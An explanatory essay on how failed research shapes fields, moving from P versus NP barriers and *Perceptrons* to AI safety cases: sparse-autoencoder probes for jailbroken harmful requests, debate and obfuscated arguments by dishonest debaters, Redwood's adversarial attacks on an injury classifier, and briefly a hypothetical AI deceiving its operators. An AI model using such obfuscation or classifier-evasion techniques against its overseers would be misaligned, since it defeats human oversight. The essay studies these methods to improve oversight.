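Other researchers studied circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. They looked for a property that no function computed by a small circuit has, hoping to show that some NP problem has it. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that the known proofs used properties that many random functions have and that a computer can test for efficiently. But cryptographers believe that small circuits can compute functions that no efficient test can tell from random ones. Testing for such a property would tell them apart, because many random functions have it and no function computed by a small circuit does. If the cryptographers are right, proofs that use such properties cannot separate P from NP.

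By 2008 researchers had proved some more modest results by methods that got past both barriers. In *Algebrization*, Aaronson and Wigderson looked for a third barrier that might explain why those methods had not gone further. They showed that the newer methods still work when machines have access to an oracle and to an extension of it built from polynomials, and that methods of this type cannot settle P versus NP either.

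P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, so the barriers have not yet led anyone to a solution. But they have given researchers a quick way to check a proposed proof. If every step would still work with an oracle, the proof must contain a mistake. The barriers are also more reliable than a series of failed attempts because they don't depend on the earlier researchers' skill. Each barrier excludes a precisely defined class of methods, so researchers could look outside that class. Physicists had been less careful about the scope of Coleman and Mandula's theorem, and many readers had made the same mistake with *Perceptrons*, a book about neural networks published two years after the theorem.

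### What *Perceptrons* proved, and what people took from it

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. A training rule corrects the weights after each mistake. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks cannot do some apparently easy tasks.

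The simplest example is "exclusive or", in which the network should answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is t, the network must satisfy four conditions:

- With neither input on, it answers no, so 0 ≤ t.
- With only the first on, it answers yes, so w₁ > t.
- With only the second on, it answers yes, so w₂ > t.
- With both on, it answers no, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

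Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. Training therefore cannot find values that satisfy all the conditions.

Minsky and Papert also studied perceptrons with a first stage of fixed detectors, each of which covers part of an image. Such a perceptron can tell whether an image contains an odd number of dots only if at least one detector covers the whole image. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, it needs detectors that cover larger areas as the image grows.

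These proofs apply to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. A network with a middle layer can compute "exclusive or". One middle unit turns on when at least one input is on, another turns on when both are, and the output unit turns on when only the first of these is on. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they had no good way to train the middle layer. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile". They called this an intuitive judgement and said that testing it was an important research problem.

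Triple Ampersand (2020) relates the popular story that the book brought on an "AI winter", in which AI research disappeared for a decade and a half. That is an exaggeration. Research on neural networks declined, but symbolic AI continued to attract researchers and money in the early 1970s. Minsky and Papert favoured this approach, which programmed computers to manipulate symbols according to explicit rules.

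The sociologist Olazaran, in a 1996 history, also doubts that the proofs alone caused this decline. He argues that people came to accept the book as a reason to abandon neural networks because symbolic AI was becoming established, with its own funding and authority. Researchers in the field disagreed about what the results meant. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* reports that Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that the defence agency ARPA gave far more money to symbolic AI than the Navy gave to Rosenblatt. Some groups had left neural networks before 1969, partly because they could not train several layers. The book probably hastened a decline that was already under way.

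Papert, who was not a neutral witness, found the popular story too neat. In *One AI or Many?*, he wrote that the standard history was a romantic tale, in which he had a part, about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. Research on neural networks revived, and the leading AI systems now use networks with many layers. Minsky and Papert's proofs still hold, but their guess about deeper networks was wrong. Readers who treated the guess as part of the proof gave up on an approach nobody had properly tested.

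Giving up on a good idea too soon is harder to correct than persisting with a hopeless one. Researchers who persist get another reason to stop each time they fail, but if they all abandon an idea, they collect no more evidence about it and may never discover their mistake.

### Why a field may want some people to carry on

A few researchers continued to work on neural networks through the 1970s. This may have been a poor bet for each of them, but it was useful for everyone else. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) explains how that can happen.

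Kitcher starts with the eighteenth-century rivalry between Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. Suppose the evidence favoured phlogiston by 51 to 49 one morning, and an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist worked only on the likelier theory, they would all change sides at once. Kitcher thinks this would be a bad way to run a field, and would rather have some chemists work on the less likely theory, even if every chemist agrees that it is less likely.

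His main example is a molecule whose structure chemists want to discover. They can use X-rays, which is the better method, or build models and guess. Kitcher supposes that a method's chance of success with n workers is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is its chance with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. For simplicity, he assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. If N workers are available, and splitting them is worthwhile at all, the best number to assign to the better method is

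n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

For 20 chemists, with k = 0.2, p₁ = 0.6 for X-rays and p₂ = 0.3 for models, the formula gives 11.7, so about 12 should use X-rays and 8 should build models.

| How the chemists choose | X-rays | Models | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the better method | 20 | 0 | 59% |
| Everyone tries to win a prize | 15 | 5 | 76% |
| Best division for the field | 12 | 8 | 79% |

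The second row is based on Kitcher's suggestion that ambition can help. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone who uses the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. A crowded method then becomes less attractive, so some chemists move to the other out of self-interest. With these figures, they stop moving when 15 are using X-rays and 5 are building models, which is nearly as good for the field as the best division.

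The model also gives the number of people who should remain after a failure. Suppose an early attempt at building models fails. If the attempt had a detection probability of 0.2, the posterior formula lowers the chance that the method is workable from 0.3 to about 0.26. If p₁ stays at 0.6, 8 of the 20 chemists should still build models. With a detection probability of 0.9, the chance falls to 0.04, and only 3 should. Those 3 raise the field's chance of success by about one percentage point, so they might do more good on another problem.

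Kitcher's result depends on how quickly adding researchers to a method starts to help. Some methods yield almost nothing until enough people work on them. Nobody wants to be the first to leave the popular method for one of these, so ambitious researchers can all end up on the same one. He suggests that laboratory heads can solve this by moving whole groups to another method at once.

The model also assumes that researchers have a fair idea of each method's chances of success. Kitcher defends this as an idealisation of the rough judgements that scientists make anyway, such as a sense that too many people are using one method. After a failure, though, people disagree about those judgements.

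### When sharing results loses the better option

If everyone hears of the same failures, they may all abandon an approach at the same time. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) showed how this can mislead a group even when each member reasons well.

In his example, four medical researchers must choose between an established treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one.

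Suppose the new treatment is better, but both of these researchers get slightly discouraging results. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so it multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two thirds. If all four researchers hear of both results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four now prefer the old treatment. Using it gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never find out that they were wrong.

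The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, she would have stayed at about 0.56 and tested the treatment again.

Zollman then ran computer simulations of groups with different patterns of communication, including cycles, where each researcher shares results with two neighbours, and complete networks, where everybody shares with everybody. Groups in complete networks settled on an answer sooner but were more likely to abandon the better option. In six-person groups where only one person was still testing the new option, complete networks were almost three times as likely as the most reliable pattern to have nobody testing it in the next round.

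Other researchers can benefit from a failure only if they hear of it. But if the model describes real research, a small field can also react too quickly to a few unlucky results.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that this happens only under narrow conditions. In Zollman's simulations, the old option worked 50 per cent of the time and the better one 50.1 per cent. Rosenstock and colleagues repeated them with larger differences between the options, different amounts of data and groups of up to 100. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better option worked 51 per cent of the time, and it vanished at 52.5 per cent.

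In larger groups, restricting communication improved accuracy less and added more delay. With 100 researchers and a better option that worked 50.1 per cent of the time, complete networks chose correctly in 99.12 per cent of runs and took 20 rounds on average. Cycles chose correctly in every run but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

Sharing less therefore helps mainly in small groups that collect little data at a time and compare options that are almost equally good. Some fields may be like that, but Rosenstock and colleagues say that nobody knows which real communities the model fits. When the options are that close, choosing the worse one does little harm. A difference of 0.1 percentage points is one extra success per 1,000 patients.

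They also doubt that researchers who are short of data should share less of it. It would be better for some to keep testing both options, or for the group to demand more evidence before dropping one. This seems right for failed projects too. A field can publish a failure promptly and still fund a second team, and Kitcher's model gives a rough idea of when a second team is worth funding.

In a later survey, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that keeping a range of approaches matters only for difficult problems. He cites laboratory experiments in which groups sometimes searched better when their members saw less of each other's work, but notes that such groups take longer to agree. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the same measures can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

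### What hand-picked histories cannot show

Zollman and others have used the history of stomach ulcers as a real example of his model. Some researchers once suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, while others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported examining 1,180 people and finding no bacteria in the lining of their stomachs. His method was unsuitable for detecting the spiral bacteria that mattered, so he was very unlikely to find them. In the usual story, doctors believed him and dropped the bacterial theory until the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified the bacterium that causes most ulcers.

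Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether the bacterial theory had much support before Palmer's study. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the preceding decade. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and one of those discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 mentioned acid. They acknowledge that their database search may have missed some papers, and it did not cover other languages. Still, their count makes it unlikely that Palmer's failure turned the field away from bacteria.

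They also suspect that better examples will be hard to find. When a mistaken result circulates widely, more people can notice the mistake. And when someone reports evidence against a promising theory, its supporters usually argue instead of giving up. Two other researchers, Freedberg and Barron, had warned about Palmer's type of method years earlier, in a paper that Palmer cited.

People remember failures that turned out to matter and forget most of the rest, which is a problem for any argument from famous cases, including the four above. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 failed projects helped their fields. If historians write about 40 of those 50 and only 10 of the other 950, then 80 per cent of the failures they write about were helpful, compared with 5 per cent of all failures.

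The same bias affects stories about persistence. Kitcher praises the geologist Alexander du Toit for defending the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists thought that moving a continent would take impossibly large forces. Geologists later accepted that continents move, which is why people still tell the story. Few people write about those who spent a career defending a theory that turned out to be wrong, so du Toit's example doesn't show how often persistence succeeds.

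Researchers realise that a field gave up on an idea too soon only when someone returns to it and makes it work. If nobody had found a good way to train deeper networks, people might now credit *Perceptrons* with saving computer scientists decades of wasted effort. Other abandoned ideas might also have worked, but until someone tries them again, they look the same as dead ends.

Historical cases can still show how a failure helped or misled people, and one clear case is enough to refute the claim that failures never help. The barrier proofs are valid regardless of how they were chosen as examples. But nobody can use such cases to estimate how often failed projects help their fields. That would require choosing projects before knowing how they ended, perhaps by following every project that one agency funded in a given year.

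## Which negative results in AI safety changed what researchers did next?

AI safety researchers often publish informal accounts of what went wrong and debate them, so an outsider can follow a failure from the experiment to the next project. Three of these accounts, hand-picked like the famous cases from older sciences, concern a tool for interpreting what happens inside neural networks, a scheme for judging answers that people cannot check themselves, and an attempt to train a filter that never misses.

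### What sparse autoencoders were meant to find

When a language model reads text, each layer of its network produces a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. A single number rarely stands for anything a person could name. Many researchers think the model represents a concept as a direction, which is a pattern across the whole list, and that it uses far more directions than the list has numbers.

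A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that tries to take these patterns apart. It approximates the activations x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Each d is a fixed direction, each f measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. M is often between 16,000 and a million. Training rewards a close match to x but penalises the network for using many directions at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one text. Researchers call each of the M entries a latent. They don't have to decide in advance which concepts to look for. Instead, they look at the texts that activate a latent to work out what it stands for, and might then label it "mentions of living rooms".

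*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described sparse autoencoders as an effective way to discover concepts in a language model's activations. DeepMind's interpretability team had made scaling up sparse autoencoders and studying their basic science its two main goals. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later recalled very ambitious hopes that the method would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent each one crisply, and ideally break the activations down completely. Some people hoped that a complete list of concepts would let them check a model for anything dangerous.

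Nobody knows which concepts a language model uses, so researchers mostly judged an autoencoder by how closely it rebuilt the model's activations with a given number of latents. An autoencoder could do well on that measure even if it had learned the wrong concepts.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already be useful for something. The team chose a task with a clear score, which was to tell whether a user's request is harmful even when it looks unlike the requests in the training data.

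The baseline was a linear probe, a simple existing method that works like Rosenblatt's simplest perceptron with the activations as its inputs. The team suspected that it would pick up accidental features of the training data. They hoped that a probe limited to a few latents would have to rely on the concepts that mattered, and so would cope better with unfamiliar requests.

They used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 unfamiliar ones for testing. Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, which is wording designed to trick a model into complying. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as those that only asked for the word count of a dangerous-sounding text. The test examples came from different collections and used different jailbreaks and disguises.

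The score was the chance that a probe would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

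The team had trained its autoencoders on general text, which might have put them at a disadvantage, but further training on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals. This lowered the score by less than 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so rebuilding the activations apparently lost information that the probes needed.

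Sparse autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One latent separated harmful from harmless requests very well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and similar flaws before making the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

### How stronger baselines erased the successes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a much wider comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (ICML 2025). They collected 113 sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They made the task harder in four ways they thought would favour sparse autoencoders: little training data, very unequal numbers of yes and no answers, wrong labels, and test examples unlike the training ones.

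With enough methods and datasets, some autoencoder will beat the baseline by luck. The team therefore tested whether adding autoencoder probes to five standard methods would improve a researcher's results. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on new examples. Adding the autoencoder probes gave no average improvement when data were scarce or unbalanced. Validation data are less reliable for choosing a method when labels are wrong or test examples are unfamiliar, so in those cases the team compared one autoencoder probe directly with a simple linear one, and again found no advantage. One latent, for the phrase "living room", scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations.

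Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes that combined information from the whole text instead of using only the activations at the last word. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and the autoencoder probes' win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the baseline still used only the last word. When the baseline also combined information from the whole text, the win rate fell to 8.7 per cent.

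In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) recall that they repeatedly found promising results for sparse autoencoders, then searched hard for a strong baseline and saw the advantage disappear. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform the baselines. A weak baseline makes a useless method more likely to look successful, so the earlier successes were also weaker evidence than they had seemed.

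### Did the test measure the right thing?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that these experiments tested a different hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. In his view, even a perfect autoencoder, which split all of the activations into understandable concepts, might not produce probes that worked much better on unfamiliar data. He thought the hypothesis was worth testing, but that the result was better evidence of the limits of interpretability in general than of the limits of sparse autoencoders.

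Marks was in effect saying that the test had a low detection probability. Smith and colleagues partly agreed, since they were "a lot more confused" afterwards about whether even the best possible autoencoder should win. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoders might have learned those concepts badly. The team guessed that both were partly true, and better training could fix only the second problem.

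Nanda replied that this test was not the only reason he had changed his mind. Several attempts to use sparse autoencoders for practical tasks had failed, including making models forget dangerous knowledge. The autoencoders also had known defects, such as missing concepts, and their few successes seemed narrow or contrived. He argued that if they were as good as people had hoped, finding a use for them should not be so hard.

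This is a reasonable way to combine weak evidence. Suppose a good autoencoder had a 0.3 chance of winning each contest. One loss would multiply the odds that the autoencoders are good by 0.7, and four independent losses would multiply them by about 0.24. The losses were not fully independent, because Nanda and his colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both probing studies, and both relied mainly on the same collection of autoencoders. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on a different language model with another group's autoencoders, which makes it less likely that one faulty collection explains all the losses.

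Marks also argued that if a simple method does a job well without interpreting the model, then interpretability as a whole is less necessary for that job than people thought. He counts a linear probe as such a method when researchers use it only to sort examples. So the failure might count against interpretability more broadly, even if it was a poor test of sparse autoencoders.

The results are strong evidence against using current autoencoders to detect concepts that researchers can already name and label. They are weaker evidence against using autoencoders to discover unexpected concepts, which Nanda still considered promising. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had invested too much in the method, but they did not say that others should stop working on it.

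### What happened to sparse autoencoders afterwards

The DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one tool among others. It turned to comparing different versions of a model, interpreting models deliberately trained to deceive, and studying models that reason at length before answering. The failure also led the team to recommend linear probes, which had worked so well that it expected them to monitor leading models for unsafe behaviour with little computation.

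Other groups continued this line of research. Anthropic developed cross-layer transcoders, a related method for tracing how a model's latents affect one another across its layers. Some critics of sparse autoencoders liked this work, partly because it treated the latents as useful approximations rather than claiming they were the model's true concepts.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got around the lack of known answers by testing four leading designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in important ways, but the test confirms that an autoencoder can rebuild its input fairly well with mostly wrong features. Marks's objection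 doesn't apply, because the test doesn't depend on whether good concepts make good probes. Korznikov and colleagues still called the method promising, while noting that negative results on practical tasks were accumulating.

### Debate and the flaw that nobody can find

Sparse autoencoders failed a comparison, and researchers still disagree about why. In a project on debate, the researchers could describe the obstacle exactly.

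In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue for different answers in short statements, and a human decides which was more truthful and useful. The debaters can narrow a large disagreement down to one small point that the human can check. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with little computing power can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

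Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate around 2020 with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, so the researchers changed the rules. For example, they introduced a fixed format of claims and objections when debaters avoided giving precise answers. Debaters also made vague statements and later changed what they claimed to have meant, so the researchers added a rule for AI debates that lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement.

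Researchers studying AI debate found no solution to what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater divides a false claim into many plausible steps. Everyone may know that the conclusion is wrong, but nobody, including the debater, knows which step contains the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number, the product of two unknown primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater argues that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false. To say which, the honest debater would have to know roughly where a factor lies. Narrowing that down far enough would mean factoring the number, which nobody can do in practice. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the range, nearly every piece that anyone checks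 will contain no factor.

They doubted that this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. In the physics debates, however, dishonest debaters could use a general method. They asserted supporting claims that were each probably true if their answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if it was wrong. If a debater makes ten such claims for a wrong answer, and the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about one in 1,000. The argument almost certainly contains a mistake, but the debater doesn't know where it is.

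Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of some honest arguments and already had about 30 steps. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest debater on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. The dishonest debater could also attack such an argument by saying it must contain a flaw somewhere.

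As a result, Barnes and Christiano no longer expected debate to verify every claim that has a long argument whose individual steps people can understand. If the debaters have limited computing power, people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it contains many flaws. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument. Others had raised the theoretical problem years earlier, and Barnes and Christiano added the finding that people could often exploit it in ordinary language.

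They had therefore ruled out much less than debate as a whole. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, later built part of its research agenda on *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the pieces still missing.

### A protocol designed to meet the obstacle

The first way researchers found to avoid the problem had a considerable drawback. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) introduced protocols in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a human could judge, so they lose the advantage of narrowing it down to one disputed point.

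Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, restored that advantage by changing what the second debater has to do. The protocol works as follows:

1. The prover, Alice, answers a question and breaks her answer into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
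4. They repeat this until the subclaim is simple enough for a human to judge.

In each round, Alice can earn points if Bob's new probabilities don't fit his previous one and she correctly said in which direction he was wrong. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, all of which must be true, and one is false but neither debater can tell which. Under the old rules, Bob had to find the false one, and would succeed one time in ten. Under the new rules, he can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice can't tell either, so she will probably pick a true one, where Bob's probability is wrong by only 0.1. If she hides another mistake in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little by hiding mistakes.

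Bob can also use this trick against a true claim. If all ten subclaims are true, he can say that exactly one is false. His overall conclusion is then completely wrong, but he is wrong by only 0.1 about each subclaim. The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is a number fixed in advance.

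Suppose a claim is true if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If a proof needs all 99 of its steps, ρ is 99.

The theorem also requires Alice to know the right answer to every subclaim in her honest argument, and Bob to have access to the same abilities as Alice. The amount of computation Bob needs rises extremely fast with q, the number of subclaims per round. It includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The first published version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused a mistake in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the mistake.

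If Alice's argument is unstable, an honest Bob can still win on average against a false claim. The protocol therefore doesn't reward obfuscation, but it also rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments.

Elizabeth Barnes, who had led the earlier experiments with Christiano, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. She admired the technical work but did not think it solved her original examples. She had always seen the problem as telling honest fragile arguments from dishonest ones, since a judge could already stay safe by ignoring anything suspicious. Brown-Cohen and Irving concede part of this in the summary. They can show that a stable argument exists when enough independent evidence supports a claim, but they do not know whether most questions have one.

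Barnes seems right that the protocol leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved. It mostly provides a guarantee for robust arguments, one of the two kinds of argument that she and Christiano had said people might still trust. That is still progress, because their description of robust arguments was informal and the new one is exact enough for others to prove things about.

### What the exact description made possible

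Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, designed a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim to examine. If Alice is lying and Bob randomises his choice in the right way, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim in each round. His chance of picking a false subclaim in all d rounds is therefore at least 1/ρᵈ.

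| How the claim depends on 99 subclaims | ρ | Chance of catching a lie in three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds support it, and a majority is enough | about 4 | about 1 in 64 |
| 50 support it, and a majority is enough | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

Bob would need about 190 repetitions to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the lie in the first kind of argument. In the last kind, repetition would have no advantage over checking every step.

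Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do substantially better for the same argument if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask for judgements but assumes nothing about how people make them. All earlier theoretical work on debate had treated judgement this way. Researchers who want to handle fragile arguments now know that they must stop doing so, just as people working on P versus NP learned from the barrier proofs which kinds of method to abandon.

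Other researchers have used robustness to remove the need for a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) raise a different concern, that debate assumes one of the two AI systems is truthful. They show how a weak checker can question a single untrusted system when the final answer would still hold if a small fraction of the judgements were wrong. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) make this more efficient by returning the system to an earlier state between questions, so that it cannot adapt its answers. In a small demonstration, the checker needed a median of about 76 judgements, whereas direct calculation would have taken up to 67 million.

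Experiments lag behind the theory. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found a separate obstacle in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, which is that manipulative rhetoric can sway human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explicitly does not address obfuscation. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of both the original proposal and the 2025 protocol, said in 2025 that most experiments since the first ones had been too weak to detect the problem. Good average results in such experiments are therefore little evidence that it has gone away.

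### Redwood's filter for violent fiction

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, started with the more practical aim of making AI systems' mistakes extremely rare, which developers would need to do if a single mistake by a powerful system could be catastrophic. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to do this with adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that a system gets wrong and then train the system on them.

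The researchers used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. One model continued a story, and a second model, the classifier, was meant to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. They wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through. Contractors looked for continuations that fooled the classifier, helped by a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. With the tool, they needed about 13 minutes to find a failure in the first version.

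On ordinary stories, the filter with a very strict threshold cut the rate of injurious continuations from about 2.4 per cent to a few in 100,000. But the adversarial training did not lower that rate further, so most of the reduction came from simple filtering. It also did not eliminate the worst failures. After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent probability of describing an injury, low enough to pass.

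In September 2022, Redwood Research wrote that the project had fallen well short of its target and that its first announcement had been too positive in tone. But Redwood also said it had not demonstrated a negative result, because poor choices in training could explain what had happened.

There was good evidence for this. The models were small and had not learned much from the roughly 6,000 adversarial examples. The instructions rewarded contractors for getting low scores from the classifier, however mild the injury, so they mostly submitted borderline cases, such as an indirect mention of a throat slit the day before. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with its final tools, so contractors could keep using the same few tricks. The classifier may have learned to recognise those tricks instead of injuries.

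Redwood also came to think it had chosen the wrong task. Its classifier could fail just because it misunderstood a sentence. A larger model would have made fewer such mistakes, but researchers would have learned little about safety from the improvement. The catastrophes that worry Redwood most would require a skilled AI system, for example one that could break into a data centre and feed its operators false information. A system that can do this should also be able to avoid doing it, given the right training.

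Redwood's adversarial training project used small models, borderline examples and few updates, so it was unlikely to show that adversarial training can work, even if it can. This version did not produce a reliable filter. Redwood concluded only that people should not expect to achieve robustness in difficult settings while making many mistakes. The failure is at most weak evidence against adversarial training in general.

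Outside critics argued in 2023 that the failure should have surprised nobody. Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make image classifiers robust, with little success even against changes that people can barely see. Redwood had allowed attackers to write anything they liked, which is much harder to defend against. The critics thought Redwood could have saved considerable time and money by reading more of the literature and talking to specialists.

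A researcher who had advised Redwood disagreed with the critics about the project's ambition. He thought that most research projects aim too low and that defending against unrestricted attacks was a good goal. In his view, the team's mistake was to add a second ambitious goal, working with a kind of failure that only human judgement could define, when it cared mainly about the first. He thought it should have started with the simplest case. The critics then clarified that they did not object to the choice of problem but thought the team needed a new idea before tackling it.

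Redwood had turned to simpler settings before the critics wrote. It tried adversarial training on tasks a computer could check, so it would not have to wait for contractors. It stopped after several months with less progress than it had wanted. The adviser thought Redwood could have stopped after one or two months, and that unfamiliarity with earlier research had caused some of the delay. Redwood then shifted much of its effort to interpretability and did not repeat the injury project with the faults corrected.

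## What can outsiders learn when an AI safety organisation gives up or closes?

Redwood published enough about its filter for outsiders to argue over what went wrong. When MIRI gave up its main research programme in 2020, it had kept nearly all of the work private, so outsiders had little information beyond its yearly updates. Other AI safety organisations have closed for reasons that have little to do with their ideas.

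### MIRI's private research, 2017 to 2020

MIRI works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. From about 2013 its main approach was agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. One result was logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

By early 2017, senior staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks, might arrive sooner than they had assumed. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) announced some new safety research, which it called "very preliminary and exploratory". MIRI planned to keep this work private until at least late 2017, partly because the results might help others build AGI faster. It planned to spend about $2.25 million in total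 that year.

The same update gave outsiders a way to check MIRI's public research. Nate Soares, the executive director, had forecast MIRI's progress in each of five areas on a scale from 1 to 5, and later graded the actual progress. Of his ten forecasts for 2015 and 2016, five matched the grades, two were too low and three were too high. He was grading his own organisation's work, but readers could look at the papers and disagree. The update included no such forecasts for the private research.

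In *2018 Update* (2018), Soares described MIRI's private research in general terms. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which automatically makes many small adjustments until the network performs well. Nobody designs the resulting reasoning, and MIRI expected an AGI built this way to be too opaque to align. It was looking for another way to build powerful systems, so that people could understand them from the start. It was also trying to work out how to make some parts of thinking transparent, and to turn some of the deeper alignment problems into computer experiments. Its programmers wrote much of the code in Haskell, a language closely linked to mathematical logic.

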